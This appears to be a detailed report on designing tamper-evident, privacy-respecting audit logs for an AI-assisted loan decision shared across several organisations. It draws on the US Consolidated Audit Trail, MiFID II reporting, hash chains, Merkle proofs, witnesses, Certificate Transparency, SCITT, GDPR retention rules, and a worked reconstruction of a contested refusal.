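The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) collects records of orders and trades in US shares and options from exchanges and brokers. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for financial regulation, traces its origin to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when nearly $1 trillion of market value disappeared within minutes. At the time, regulators had to combine one audit trail for certain shares, another for options, and electronic questionnaires they sent to brokers.

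In 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges to plan a consolidated audit trail. It approved their plan in 2016, and the exchanges reported that the system was complete in July 2024.

CAT links orders without requiring organisations to share a number in advance, using what the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), dated 27 March, describes as a "daisy chain". Suppose a customer's broker numbers an order A-17 and sends it to a second broker, which numbers it B-52 and sends it to an exchange, which numbers it X-903. The second broker reports both A-17 and B-52, and the exchange reports both B-52 and X-903. The repository connects the three numbers and gives every event in the chain one CAT order number. If the second broker's report is missing, the chain breaks into two pieces with no number in common.

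The loan organisations could use the same method if the bureau refused to store the bank's case identifier. Each organisation would only need to record its own number and the number it received from the previous organisation, but any missing entry would then break the chain.

#### Volume, speed and errors

The 2016 plan expected about 14.6 trillion records a year. CAT received 109 trillion events in 2022 and 154 trillion in 2024, more than ten times the estimate. Its cloud fees were $136 million in 2022 and $135 million in 2024, so the cost per million events fell from about $1.25 to $0.88.

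To save money, the SEC has accepted slower and less complete links. CAT used to deliver provisional links the day after a trade. *Declawing The CAT* (Brady, 2025) explains that CAT now has to deliver only the final links, five trading days after the trade, unless regulators ask for provisional links sooner. It used to rebuild the history of an order whenever records arrived late, but now does a more limited update each quarter, for trades from the past three years. Since 2024 it has not had to link market makers' options quotes. Five days is quick enough for investigating a complaint that arrives after eight months, but would have been too slow for the agency's officer, who needed to know about the correction within 80 minutes.

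The plan initially allowed up to 5% of reported events to contain errors. A percentage is a poor guide at this scale, since even 0.01% of 154 trillion events is 15.4 billion faulty records. It also doesn't show whether the particular record the trader needs is right. Under a November 2026 proposal, the SEC would drop such numerical limits. Katten's *Letting the CAT in*, a law firm's summary, reports that exchanges and brokers would have to correct faulty data, keep written procedures for doing so, and review those procedures every year. That seems closer to what an investigator needs, but without published limits, outsiders may find it harder to see whether reporting is getting worse.

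#### Who pays, and who decides

In 2016 the SEC expected CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The 2025 budget was initially about $249 million, but the exchanges later cut it to $188 million. The 2026 budget is about $156 million. Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail* reports that building the system cost more than $500 million.

The exchanges and brokers have fought over the bill for years. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's 2023 order on how to divide it. CAT LLC, the company the exchanges set up to run CAT, therefore assumed no income in its *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025). It projected that a $119 million reserve at the start of 2026 would become a $37 million deficit by the end of the year. In February 2026 the trading firm Citadel Securities asked the SEC to stop CAT from spending money collected under the old order.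 *SEC Rejects Call To Halt Consolidated Audit Trail Spending* (Corso, 2026) reported that the SEC declined to act immediately. A month later the SEC approved a new funding model, and CAT LLC's revised *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026) projected $15.1 million in fees for the rest of the year, two-thirds of it from brokers.

CAT has also caused a dispute about privacy. Katten's *Texas Court Stays CAT Class Action, But Reporting Must Continue* covers a lawsuit in which industry groups claim that CAT is unconstitutional. A judge put the case on hold in July 2025 while the SEC reviewed the system. The SEC had already stopped the collection of social security numbers in 2020 and of American customers' names and addresses in early 2025. In January 2026 it let the exchanges delete the names and addresses already in CAT. These changes reduce the harm that a data breach could do. CAT can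 still show what happened to an order, but regulators who want to know who placed it must now use the older electronic questionnaires.

When the SEC asked in April 2026 what to do with the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), Better Markets urged it not to dismantle the system any further. FINRA (2026), the brokers' self-regulatory body, argued that a consolidated trail is essential to overseeing the markets. *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, from the brokers' trade association SIFMA, blames flawed governance for insular decisions and large cost overruns.

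On 20 November the SEC proposed to take over CAT from its 29 owners and fund it with money from Congress. The SEC's announcement, carried in Newsfile's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026), cites challenges caused by decentralised governance. Brokers and exchanges would report much the same data, but to the SEC or a company it chooses. Katten points out that the SEC recovers its budget through fees on exchanges, so brokers and their customers will probably still pay in the end. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). In August, Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* reported that a change was unlikely before late 2027.

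CAT is still useful. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* reports that the SEC has cited CAT data in prosecuting an alleged $47 million scheme to trade ahead of other investors' orders. The SEC also considered the system necessary enough to keep, although the Project 2025 manifesto, to which the SEC's current chairman contributed, had called for abolishing it.

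For the loan, CAT's difficulties with governance are more relevant than its difficulties with volume. Records of a few hundred loan applications a week would fit on a laptop. CAT's 29 owners were all in one industry, under one regulator that could compel them to report, yet they took 12 years to complete the system and then disagreed about the bill. The bank, the agency and the bureau have different regulators, and the model company may be in another country. A central repository of loan decisions would also identify people who had been refused credit, and many others would want that information.

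### Naming the person or algorithm: EU transaction reports

CAT tracks orders from firm to firm. The loan record also needs to show who was responsible within each organisation, as trade reports do under the EU's securities trading rules (usually called MiFID II, after the directive). When an investment firm reports a trade to its national regulator, it must give codes identifying the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision and the one responsible for executing it. If several people made the decision together, the firm names the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it has set in advance.

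The trader's record would also be better with two such fields, one for whoever recommended the refusal and one for whoever decided it. But the rule of one name per field could hide what happened at 10:06:00. If the bank entered only its officer as the decision maker, the record would leave out the assistant, while entering only the assistant would concede the trader's main argument. The loan record should therefore name both as decision makers, with the evidence of review showing which of them actually decided.

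The EU rules also limit clock errors according to how fast the trading is. Under the technical standard that took effect in 2018, clocks could differ from universal time by at most 100 microseconds for high-frequency trading, one millisecond for most other electronic trading, and one second for voice trading. The EU has since revised its trading rules, so firms should check the current limits. The US system similarly allows brokers' clocks an error of 50 milliseconds, or one second for orders that people handle manually. Demand for better clocks is strong enough that one exchange plans to sell its members a more accurate time signal, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

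The five loan organisations could limit clock error to one second rather than microseconds. An investigator could then order any two events more than two seconds apart, which is enough when officers take 50 seconds or several hours. The vendor's clock would have exceeded this limit by 89 seconds, and an automatic hourly check would have found the fault long before the trader applied.

### Who keeps the joined trail in order

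Even with good identifiers and clocks, somebody has to notice when an entry is missing and ask for it. This job could go to whoever operates the *orchestration layer*, the software that divides a task among AI agents and passes the results between them. That operator is usually in the best position to do it because it starts the task, knows which agents took part, and can refuse to pass on a message that has no identifier.

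In the loan case, the vendor runs the orchestration layer, which covers events only up to the recommendation at 10:05:10. No such layer connected the bank and the agency. A summary passed between them, perhaps as an email attachment, and no software ensured that their records referred to the same case. The most damaging event, a confirmation based on a score that was no longer valid, happened outside the orchestrated part of the process.

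If nobody is responsible for linking the records, each organisation can keep a good log and the gaps between the logs will probably still go unnoticed until someone objects to a decision. By then it may be too late to fill them, because an organisation that kept its logs for only the six-month minimum may have deleted its record of the exchange.

The simplest remedy is for the bank and the agency to name one of the two as coordinator in the agreement that divides their authority. The bank is the natural choice because it creates the case identifier and deals with most of the other organisations. Its duties would be modest:

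- to issue case identifiers and reject messages without one
- to keep the list of event names and the tables that translate them
- to compare sent and received entries every night and ask about any that don't match
- to check the other organisations' clocks against its own
- to preserve all the parts of a case as soon as anyone objects.

The nightly comparison would not take long. If officers handle 40 applications a day and each application produces 12 messages between organisations, there are 480 messages to match. If one in 200 fails to match, staff will have to investigate two or three a day. Most of these will be routine, such as a receipt that arrived after midnight, and staff may start to dismiss them unread.

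Giving the job to the bank creates two difficulties. The bank has no power over the model company, so its contract with the vendor has to require the vendor to obtain the matching entries. The bank is also the subject of the trader's complaint, so if it finds an awkward gap in its own records, it has a reason not to look for the missing entry. The vendor has the same conflict of interest, because it would be collecting evidence about its own product. The software should therefore send the nightly list of unmatched entries directly to the agency at the same time as the bank, so that neither can alter the list before the other has seen it.

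## Protecting the record and limiting who can read it

Nightly matching covers only the messages between organisations, so the bank can still alter other entries in its own log. After the trader objects, someone at the bank might replace the officer's reason, "As recommended", with "Low score, and turnover has fallen since March", which would make the 50 seconds he spent look like the end of a careful review. The organisations therefore need records that nobody can change unnoticed. They also have to keep most people from reading those records, and they must eventually delete them, which is harder if the log is designed to prevent deletion.

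### Hash chains

The log that Ojewale and colleagues designed uses a *hash chain*. Each hash, which is 32 bytes long with the common SHA-256 function, covers the new record and the previous hash:

$$h_i = H(r_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

Here $r_i$ is the new record, $h_{i-1}$ is the hash of the entry before it, and $\|$ means joining the two end to end. If someone changes the officer's reason in entry 5,000, the stored hash of that entry no longer matches its content. Correcting that hash creates a mismatch at entry 5,001, and so on to the end of the log.

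Whoever holds the whole log can still rewrite it. The bank's administrator could change the reason and recompute every later hash, which would take a laptop a few seconds for a million short entries. The new chain would pass the verification function written by Ojewale and colleagues. Removing the newest entries is even easier, because a shorter chain is also valid. To prevent this, the bank has to give someone outside the bank a piece of evidence before it has any reason to cheat.

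### Signatures and outside timestamps

A digital signature on each entry stops anyone without the bank's private key from forging an entry. This protects the log against an intruder or a dishonest storage company, but not against the bank, which can sign a new version as easily as the old one. Signatures give more protection when another organisation keeps a copy of the signed entry. If the agency received the officer's signed approval at 10:06, the bank couldn't later produce a different one without the agency noticing.

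An intruder might also steal the key. The bank can limit the damage by changing keys every hour and destroying the old ones, so that someone who breaks in at noon can't sign a new version of the 10:06 entry. Security researchers call this *forward integrity*. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, point out that outsiders don't know when a log's operator became dishonest. An auditor therefore can't wait for suspicious behaviour before starting to check.

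The bank can also send its latest hash to an independent timestamping service, which adds the time, signs both and returns them. The latest hash depends on every earlier entry, so one timestamp covers the whole log up to that point. The bank has almost 14 hours to alter the 10:06 entry if it does this only at midnight, but at most 60 seconds if it does so every minute.

A timestamping service signs whatever it receives without comparing it to other submissions. Someone determined to cheat could keep two chains with different reasons, timestamp both, and wait to see which is more useful. That would take a lot of effort for one loan, but software could do it for every loan with almost none.

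### A Merkle proof for one record in a million

Outsiders can check the log more closely if they can do so without reading its records. But with a hash chain, proving that an approval is entry 400,000 of 1,000,000 requires handing over the 600,000 later records, most of which are about other customers.

A *Merkle tree* avoids this. The software hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this with the results until only one hash, the *root*, is left. Suppose a log has eight records, the approval is the eighth, and an auditor already holds the root. The auditor can check the approval as follows:

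1. Hash the approval.
2. Join the result to the hash of record 7, and hash the pair.
3. Join that result to the hash that covers records 5 and 6, and hash the pair.
4. Join that result to the hash that covers records 1 to 4, and hash the pair. The result should equal the root.

The bank has to supply only three hashes, and it couldn't find a different approval that leads to the same root without breaking the hash function. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$, a log of 1,000,000 records needs at most

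$$20 \text{ hashes} \times 32 \text{ bytes} = 640 \text{ bytes}.$$

The same tree provides short proofs that today's log still begins with everything in yesterday's. To check one, a client only has to remember an earlier root. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains that a client would want such a proof because the operator might benefit from adding an entry today and removing it tomorrow.

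Crosby and Wallach's tree is fast enough for this use. It handled more than 1,750 events and 8,000 audits a second in their tests, so the 480 messages a day in the earlier example would take about a quarter of a second. But these proofs only help if somebody asks for them, and Crosby and Wallach emphasise the auditing as much as the data structure.

### Witnesses

The bank could still show the agency a log in which the reason is "As recommended" and show the auditor another in which the reason mentions turnover. Each would receive valid proofs for its own version, and neither would notice the difference unless they compared roots. Showing different logs to different parties is called *equivocation*.

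A *witness* is an independent organisation that makes this comparison routinely. The bank sends it each new root with a proof that the new log extends the one the witness last signed. The witness checks the proof and signs the root, or refuses if the logs conflict. The agency and the auditor accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. The witnesses receive only hashes, so they never see a loan application.

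The number of signatures required matters more than the number of witnesses. With $n$ witnesses and $k$ signatures required per root, two conflicting logs need $2k$ signatures in total, so at least $2k - n$ witnesses must have signed both.

| Witnesses | Signatures required | Witnesses that must sign both versions | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | None | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
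| 3 | 3 | 3 | None |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

If only one signature out of three were required, the bank could fool honest witnesses by showing each a different log. Requiring four out of five gives the same protection as requiring three out of three, and lets the bank keep working when one witness has a power cut.

The bank and the agency could act as witnesses for each other, but both refused the trader and might prefer the same convenient account of what happened. If four of the five witnesses must sign, no more than two of the five should have a stake in the decision. An audit firm and a consumer organisation would be good candidates for the other places.

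### Certificate Transparency

These techniques already protect the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites. Companies called certification authorities issue them. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued a false certificate for Google, which somebody used against people in Iran. At the time, Google had no systematic way to find out that another company had issued a certificate in its name.

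Under Certificate Transparency, certificate authorities submit certificates to public logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to include the certificate. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling intend browsers to eventually refuse certificates that are not in a log, which would effectively force authorities to take part. Chrome and Safari have had such rules since 2018. Version 2.0 formally replaces the 2013 specification but has only "Experimental" status.

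Anyone who has seen a signed timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. If the operator can't provide it, that is evidence that the log isn't working properly, according to a July 2021 draft of the IETF specification *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*.

The loan organisations could copy the browsers' rule by having the agency's software refuse any score or recommendation that arrives without proof of logging. They couldn't copy the whole system, because certificates are public and loan files are not. Google also has staff who can search the logs, whereas the trader doesn't know there is anything to search for, so an auditor would have to search the logs on behalf of applicants in general.

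### SCITT and its current status

In June 2026 the IETF published a more general design called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). In *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues treat Certificate Transparency as one case of it. Their examples come from software supply chains, but they say the design works for other kinds of statement. The bureau's correction might fit this design as follows.

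| SCITT term | Meaning | For the correction at 13:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Whoever makes and signs a statement | The bureau |
| Subject | An identifier that groups statements about the same thing | The score's identifier |
| Signed statement | The content with the issuer's signature | "Version 1 is invalid; version 2 replaces it" |
| Transparency service | The operator of the log | A neutral company |
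| Registration policy | The conditions for accepting a statement | Signed by one of the five organisations |
| Receipt | Signed proof that the statement is in the log | Something the agency can check without contacting the operator |

Under the standard, an issuer that learns of a change should register a new statement with the same issuer and subject. At 14:30 the agency's software could therefore have looked up the score's identifier and found the correction. It couldn't have relied on SCITT to alert it, because SCITT doesn't cover how participants notify each other of changes.

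The operator must also register its own policy in the log, so an auditor can check whether the operator followed the rules in force at the time. If a statement is too sensitive to send, the issuer can sign and register a hash of the content instead.

The architecture, RFC 9943, is a Proposed Standard, the lower of the IETF's two levels of standard. In late November 2026, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed the programming interface as waiting for final editing and one receipt format as due for consideration on 17 December. It also listed 39 related documents, more than a dozen of them about AI agents. One draft, *Open Action Record*, covers authority, approval and outcome, which is close to what the loan needs. But these drafts are individual proposals, which anyone can submit, and the working group has not adopted them. One had already been replaced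 with a notice that it was discontinued. The bank could reasonably build on RFC 9943 now but should treat the AI-agent drafts as a source of ideas.

### Truth, completeness and order

None of these techniques proves that an entry is true. The score of 540 could have a receipt, an exact time and four witness signatures and still be wrong. According to Birkholz and colleagues, registration proves only that the issuer produced the statement. If an officer signs "reviewed" without opening the file, the log will preserve that false claim.

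The techniques don't prove that every event was entered either. Issuers can register only the convenient statements, or refuse to register any. Comparing both sides' records of an exchange exposes some missing messages, but not an event that only one organisation saw.

Even the order of entries can be misleading. If the bureau signed its correction at 13:10 but registered it at 15:00, the correction would appear after the refusal in the log. Each entry should therefore include both times, and the organisations should agree on a maximum delay between them, perhaps one minute.

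A short delay also makes lying less useful. At 10:06 the bank didn't know that the bureau would correct the score or that the trader would object. To have a more favourable record eight months later, it would have had to falsify its approvals routinely, which is much riskier than changing one entry after a complaint.

### Permanent logs and the right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people have their data erased in certain circumstances, and organisations must delete data they no longer need even if nobody asks. The trader can't use this right to remove evidence that the bank needs to defend a legal claim. But once nobody needs the evidence, the bank will have to delete personal data from a log it deliberately made hard to change.

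The usual solution is to keep the content somewhere else.

| | Deletable store | Log |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Application, score, prompt, copy of the screen, officer's name and reason | A protected fingerprint, an entry number and the time |
| Purpose | To explain the decision | To prove that nobody has changed the explanation |
| When the retention period ends | The bank deletes the contents | The fingerprint stays until the bank deletes the whole log |

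Deleting the content doesn't break the chain or the tree, because both cover the fingerprint and not the content itself.

### Why a plain hash fails

A plain hash is not a protected fingerprint, because anyone who has it can recover short data, such as the credit score, by trying every possible value. A century contains about 36,500 possible birth dates, and a computer that tries a million a second can test them all in less than a twentieth of a second.

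| Content behind the hash | Possible values | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date within a century | About 36,500 | 0.04 seconds |
| Birth date and a score from 0 to 1,000 | About 36.6 million | 37 seconds |
| Nine-digit tax number | 1 billion | 17 minutes |

The Merkle proof for the trader's record may include the hash of the next customer's record. If that record is short and predictable, the trader's lawyer could work out what it contains by hashing guesses until one matches. Specialised hardware makes this thousands of times faster.

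### Secret random values and key destruction

As with the bureau's reply, the remedy is to hash each record $m$ together with a long secret random value $s$:

$$f = H(s \,\|\, m)$$

If $s$ is 32 bytes long, there are $2^{256}$ possible values of $s$ for each birth date, far too many to try. The bank keeps $s$ in the deletable store with the record and reveals both to anyone entitled to check the entry. When the retention period ends, the bank deletes both. After that, someone who had kept a copy of the trader's application could not show that it belonged to that entry.

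Password systems also add random values, called *salts*, but normally store them beside the hashes. Storing them there would be useless here, because an attacker who could read the salt would again have only 36,500 dates to try. Each record also needs its own secret value. If the bank used one secret for the whole log, it couldn't delete that secret for the trader's record without losing the ability to check everyone else's.

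Records are harder to delete from backups. The draft logging standard, as VDE summarises it, requires secure backups for logs that an organisation must keep long term, and few banks can remove one customer from every old backup. With *key destruction*, the bank encrypts each application under a separate key and destroys that key when the retention period ends. This makes every copy of the encrypted file unreadable at once, including copies the bank has forgotten. It fails if someone has copied the key or saved a decrypted file, so the bank should still delete whatever it can find.

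After the bank deletes a record, an investigator will find a fingerprint with no matching record and may suspect a cover-up. The bank should therefore log the deletion, with the date, the rule that required it and the role of the person who authorised it.

### What the European Data Protection Board advises

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, finalised version 2.0 of its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) on 7 July 2026. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* reports very few changes from the April 2025 draft. The guidelines concern blockchains, so they apply to the bank's own log only by analogy, though a ledger that all five organisations ran together would be much closer to what they cover.

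| Technique | The EDPB's assessment |
|---|---|
| Plain hash | Generally not enough to protect personal data on a public blockchain |
| Hash with a secret value or key | Should not be linkable to the original once the secret is gone, if nobody has leaked the secret or broken the algorithm |
| Encryption | Unintelligible once the key is gone, with similar conditions, but time will overtake even the best encryption |
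| Perfectly hiding commitment | Useless to anyone once the original data and the secret value are gone |

A *commitment* fixes a value without revealing it. If the commitment is perfectly hiding, it is equally consistent with every possible value, so even unlimited computing power can't recover the original. But someone with enough computing power could then claim to have committed to a different value. For a loan record that needs to last a few years, a hash of the record together with a secret random value seems good enough.

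The EDPB treats encrypted data and hashes of personal data as personal data, and doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR. Its advice on hashes is not entirely consistent. In one passage, it prefers keeping the data elsewhere and putting only a proof of existence on the blockchain, such as a pointer, a commitment or a keyed hash. Later, it says that recording plaintext, encrypted or hashed personal data on the blockchain is "not advisable".

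The bank can avoid most of this difficulty because an audit log doesn't have to last forever. It could start a new log every quarter and delete each old one, including its fingerprints, when the retention period for its last case ends. This is easy when a log has one operator, but on a shared ledger every member would have to delete its copy, which is another reason to prefer separate logs with outside witnesses.

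The witnesses would keep old roots for longer. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for consultation, accept that data may be anonymous for one organisation but not for another. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) traces this to a ruling by the EU Court of Justice. A root might therefore be anonymous for a witness that cannot link it to anyone. The bank shouldn't rely on this for the rest of the entry. An officer's staff number is personal data too, and the time 10:06:00 may also be personal data if only one officer was on duty.

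Correction is easier to handle than erasure. The EDPB accepts that a later entry can sometimes rectify an earlier one, even though the earlier one remains. The bureau could therefore keep both versions of the score.

### Who may read the trader's record

Protecting the log from changes doesn't limit who can read it. The organisations should agree on who may read it before the first application, because otherwise each will decide for itself after a dispute has started.

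| Reader | What they could read | When |
|---|---|---|
| The trader | Their own data, both scores, the reasons and the assistant's role | On request |
| The approving officers | The evidence for applications they are deciding | Until the decision takes effect |
| The bureau | Its own replies and notices, with the receipts | When it corrects a score or handles a dispute |
| The vendor | Prompts and outputs without names, but not officers' reasons or review times | While fixing a reported fault |
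| The model company | The requests it received and its answers | While investigating a fault in the model |
| An auditor | A sample of complete cases, and proofs for the whole log | During an audit |
| A regulator | Whatever the law allows it to demand | During an inquiry |
| A court | The complete record of the disputed case, including material that it may withhold from the parties | After a claim |

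The court doesn't need anyone else's file. If the trader's case has 60 entries in a log of a million, the proofs take up at most 38,400 bytes. The bank can hand them over with the records, the secret values and the signed root, and an expert can then check them all on a laptop without access to the bank's systems.

Someone who administers the storage can often read everything in it, regardless of the permissions in the table. The bank can prevent this by encrypting the store and giving the keys to a separate team, whose software releases a key only for a stated purpose. Reading a file secretly would then take two dishonest people rather than one.

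### Logging each reading

Software that displays entries from the record should first log who is reading which entries, when and why. If it logged this afterwards, someone could read an entry and crash the program before it logged the access.

A Finnish case suggests how much of this the trader may see. A bank employee who was also a customer learned that colleagues had looked at his account data. In June 2023 the Court of Justice ruled (C-579/21) that people can find out when and why staff consulted their data. They can't normally learn which employees did so on the employer's instructions, unless they need the names to exercise their rights and the court has weighed the employees' interests. The bank should therefore record names separately from dates and purposes, so that it can release the dates and purposes without the names.

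The list of who has read which files is itself sensitive. If the head of lending could see that a regulator had opened 30 files from one branch, she would know about the inquiry before it was public. Entries for regulators should go in a part of the list that only the bank's independent auditor can open. The auditor should also look for odd patterns, such as an employee reading the files of people with no open application.

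### Aligning retention periods

An investigation can use only what every organisation has kept. Suppose the five had chosen these invented periods independently.

| Organisation | Period it chose | What is left after eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 5 years | The approval |
| Agency | 10 years | The confirmation |
| Bureau | 12 months | Both scores |
| Vendor | 6 months | Nothing |
| Model company | 30 days | Nothing |

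The agency's ten-year retention period would not help with the prompt, because nobody has a copy any more. The legal minimum of six months doesn't solve this, so the organisations need to set a common retention period in their contracts.

If the trader had three years to bring a claim, the organisations could agree to keep their records for three years and three months, to allow for a claim filed on the last day. They should all count from 14:30, when the refusal took effect. If the model company won't keep anything that long, the vendor can save a copy of each request and answer.

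Documents shouldn't all be kept for the same period. From July 2027, for example, EU anti-money-laundering law will require banks to keep identity and transaction data for at least five years after a customer relationship ends. If the trader is a customer, the bank may have to keep those data for longer, but that doesn't justify the vendor keeping its copy. All copies of the secret random values need the same deletion deadline, because one forgotten copy is enough to link a fingerprint to the trader again.

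When the trader objects, the bank should send the other four a *hold*, an instruction to stop deleting records of that case. Each should acknowledge it the same day. The hold also needs a review date, since organisations tend to forget to end one.

### Staff surveillance

A year of approval records would show in detail how fast each officer works, and a manager could use them to discipline officers. The officers would then have another reason to pad their review times.

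European law limits how employers can monitor staff. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an employee whose employer had monitored his messages on a work account. It expected national courts to ask whether the employer had given notice, how far the monitoring went, what justified it and whether something less intrusive would have worked. In Germany, works councils also have a say in introducing technology that can monitor staff performance.

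The bank can answer much of the objection with firm limits on access. Managers would see figures only for teams of at least ten, because averages for small teams can reveal individual times. In a team of two with an average of 90 seconds, an officer who takes 60 knows that his colleague takes 120. An individual's record would be opened only for a complaint, an audit or a specific suspicion, and only with a staff representative's agreement. Officers could always read their own records and could sometimes use them to defend themselves. For example, an officer who had to decide 40 applications a day could show that he never had time to read the statements.

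These limits will last only as long as the bank is willing to keep them, so they should be in an agreement with staff that management can't change alone. Both management and staff should receive the list of readings. Some monitoring would remain, because the bank can't show that anyone reviewed the trader's application without recording something about the reviewer.

### Commercial secrecy

The shared log doesn't have to contain the vendor's prompts, which may have taken years to develop, or the scoring method on which the bureau's whole business may depend. A signed pointer with a protected fingerprint is enough. If the vendor creates a separate fingerprint for each item, with its own random value, it can reveal the model version without revealing the prompt. If the trader demands more, the Dun & Bradstreet ruling lets an authority or court see the disputed information and decide how much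 to pass on.

The number of fingerprints can still reveal how many cases an organisation handles. Suppose a bank's rival acts as a witness and sees the log grow by 1,200 entries in a day. If the rival knows that each application produces about 12 entries, it can estimate that the bank handled 100 applications. The bank could hide this by adding dummy entries to reach a fixed daily total, or it could choose witnesses that aren't competitors.

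A vendor may also worry that the bank will copy its prompts and cancel the contract. A reasonable compromise is to leave an encrypted copy of the prompts with an independent custodian, who may open it only for a court, an authority or an expert whom both sides accept. Somebody then has to protect this extra copy and later delete it. But if the vendor won't let even an independent expert compare the prompt with its fingerprint, the bank won't be able to explain what instructions led to the refusal, and it would do better to buy a different assistant.

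## Testing whether a contested decision can be reconstructed

A log can pass every integrity check and still contain too little to explain a refusal. *Reconstruction* means establishing from the records what happened in a past decision, in what order and on whose authority. Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that has to explain an AI-assisted decision often doesn't hold the evidence. Business software commonly logs what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, configuration or thresholds behind a particular result. The five organisations in the loan case can find out how much evidence they are missing by trying to reconstruct a decision.

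### The procedure

The bank and the agency should jointly appoint an investigator who works for neither of them. The investigator then takes these steps in order:

1. Preserve the records. Send a hold to every organisation on the first day, and ask each for a copy of what it has and a list of what it has already deleted.
2. Check integrity. Compare the copies with the hashes, signatures and timestamps that outsiders hold, and note which entries have no such protection.
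3. Align the times. Put a corrected time beside each logged one.
4. List the gaps. Write down the entries that a complete record would contain, and mark each missing one as never made, deleted on schedule or unexplained.
5. Compare approvals with permissions. Use the register of decision rights and the access policy that were in force at the time.
6. Interview the people involved. Ask for their own account before showing them the timeline.
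7. State each finding with its evidence and a level of confidence.

The hold on deletion comes first because the organisations' software would otherwise keep deleting records while the investigator reads. The interviews come late because an officer who decided 40 applications that day will remember little about one of them, and the documents show what to ask. An officer who sees the timeline before giving their own account may sincerely "remember" whatever fits it.

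Three levels are probably enough for the last step. A finding is *proved* if it rests on an entry that its holder could not have changed unnoticed, or on matching entries from two organisations. It is *inferred* if the evidence makes it more likely than the alternatives, and the report should name the best alternative. Anything else is *not known*, even if everyone involved believes it.

### The trader's loan after eight months

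Suppose the organisations had adopted only some of the measures in the earlier sections. The hold reaches the bank, the agency and the bureau in time, but the vendor deleted its logs two months ago and the model company deleted its own after 30 days. The vendor still has its technical documentation and a list of releases, so it can identify the release it was offering customers that day.

An outside service timestamped the bank's log every midnight, so nobody can have changed the officer's approval since the night of the refusal, though somebody could have changed it earlier that day. The agency's database has no such protection, but it matches the agency's signed confirmation from 14:30, which the bank has. The bureau signed its reply containing the 540.

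The vendor's clock was fast, so it timestamped the recommendation after the approval, but the bank's own entry for receiving the recommendation shows that it came first. The investigator can still tell that the vendor's clock was at least 89.4 seconds fast, but can no longer calculate an upper limit because the vendor's entry for receiving the request was deleted.

The bureau's log shows that notice 212, announcing the correction, was sent to the bank at 13:11, but it contains no receipt. The bank's log goes from notice 211 to notice 213. The bank therefore missed notice 212, and its staff never asked for it despite the gap in the numbering.

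The register lists both officers for loans of this size. The assistant read the account data at 10:03:20, while the trader's permission was in force. The summary sent to the agency contained only the score and the recommendation.

In the interviews, the bank's officer says he always reads the bank statements, but this doesn't establish that he read them that morning. The log shows he opened the application at 09:51, but the bank didn't record which documents he opened, and his stated reason was "As recommended". The agency's officer doesn't remember the trader. She says her screen never showed the age of a score, which the investigator can check by opening the same release of the agency's software.

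| Finding | Confidence | Evidence, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The bureau supplied a score of 540 and later corrected it to 610 | Proved | The bureau's signed reply and its matching record |
| The recommendation reached the bank before the officer accepted it | Proved | Two entries from the bank's clock, timestamped that night |
| Both officers had authority over a loan of €300,000 | Proved | The register version that both organisations signed |
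| The agency confirmed the refusal after the correction | Proved, unless a clock was wrong by 40 minutes or more | The bureau's signed notice of 13:11 and the agency's signed confirmation |
| The bureau sent the notice but the bank's staff never saw it | Inferred | The missing number 212; the bank may instead have received the notice and lost the entry |
| The agency's officer saw 540 without its age | Inferred | The stored summary and the old software; she may have looked up the score elsewhere |
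| The assistant was running the vendor's current release | Inferred | The release list; the bank may have been moved to it late |
| The bank's officer read the statements | Not known | Only his account of his usual practice |
| The prompt, the standing instructions and the exact model version | Not known | Deleted by the vendor and the model company |
| Whether the assistant used a saved copy of the account data after 10:30 | Not known | Deleted by the vendor |

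The bank and the agency can reopen the application on the proved findings, because they confirmed the refusal on a score that the bureau had already corrected. But the findings do not establish why the assistant recommended refusal, which the trader may be entitled to know.

### Why the right order does not prove a cause

A recommendation that arrived after the approval could not have influenced it, but the order of events can't establish that an earlier recommendation did. The officer opened the application at 09:51 and might have decided by 10:04 to refuse it because of falling turnover. He would then have accepted the recommendation because it matched his own view, and the log entries would be the same as if it had persuaded him.

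Another scenario from Ojewale and colleagues has the same difficulty on a larger scale. A health system uses an AI assistant to draft visit notes, and its safety office finds a cluster of delayed follow-ups after abnormal test results. In many of these cases, the clinician had used the assistant. If clinicians used it in 80% of the delayed cases and also in 80% of all visits, the cluster is no evidence against the assistant. The investigators therefore also need records of visits that went well, including how often clinicians accepted a draft with few changes.

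For a single loan, the best evidence would be a provisional decision that the officer recorded before seeing the recommendation. If he had entered "grant" at 10:04 and "refuse" at 10:06, with no new document in between, the recommendation would be by far the most likely reason for the change. Requiring a provisional decision every time would slow officers down, but the bank could require one for a random sample of applications.

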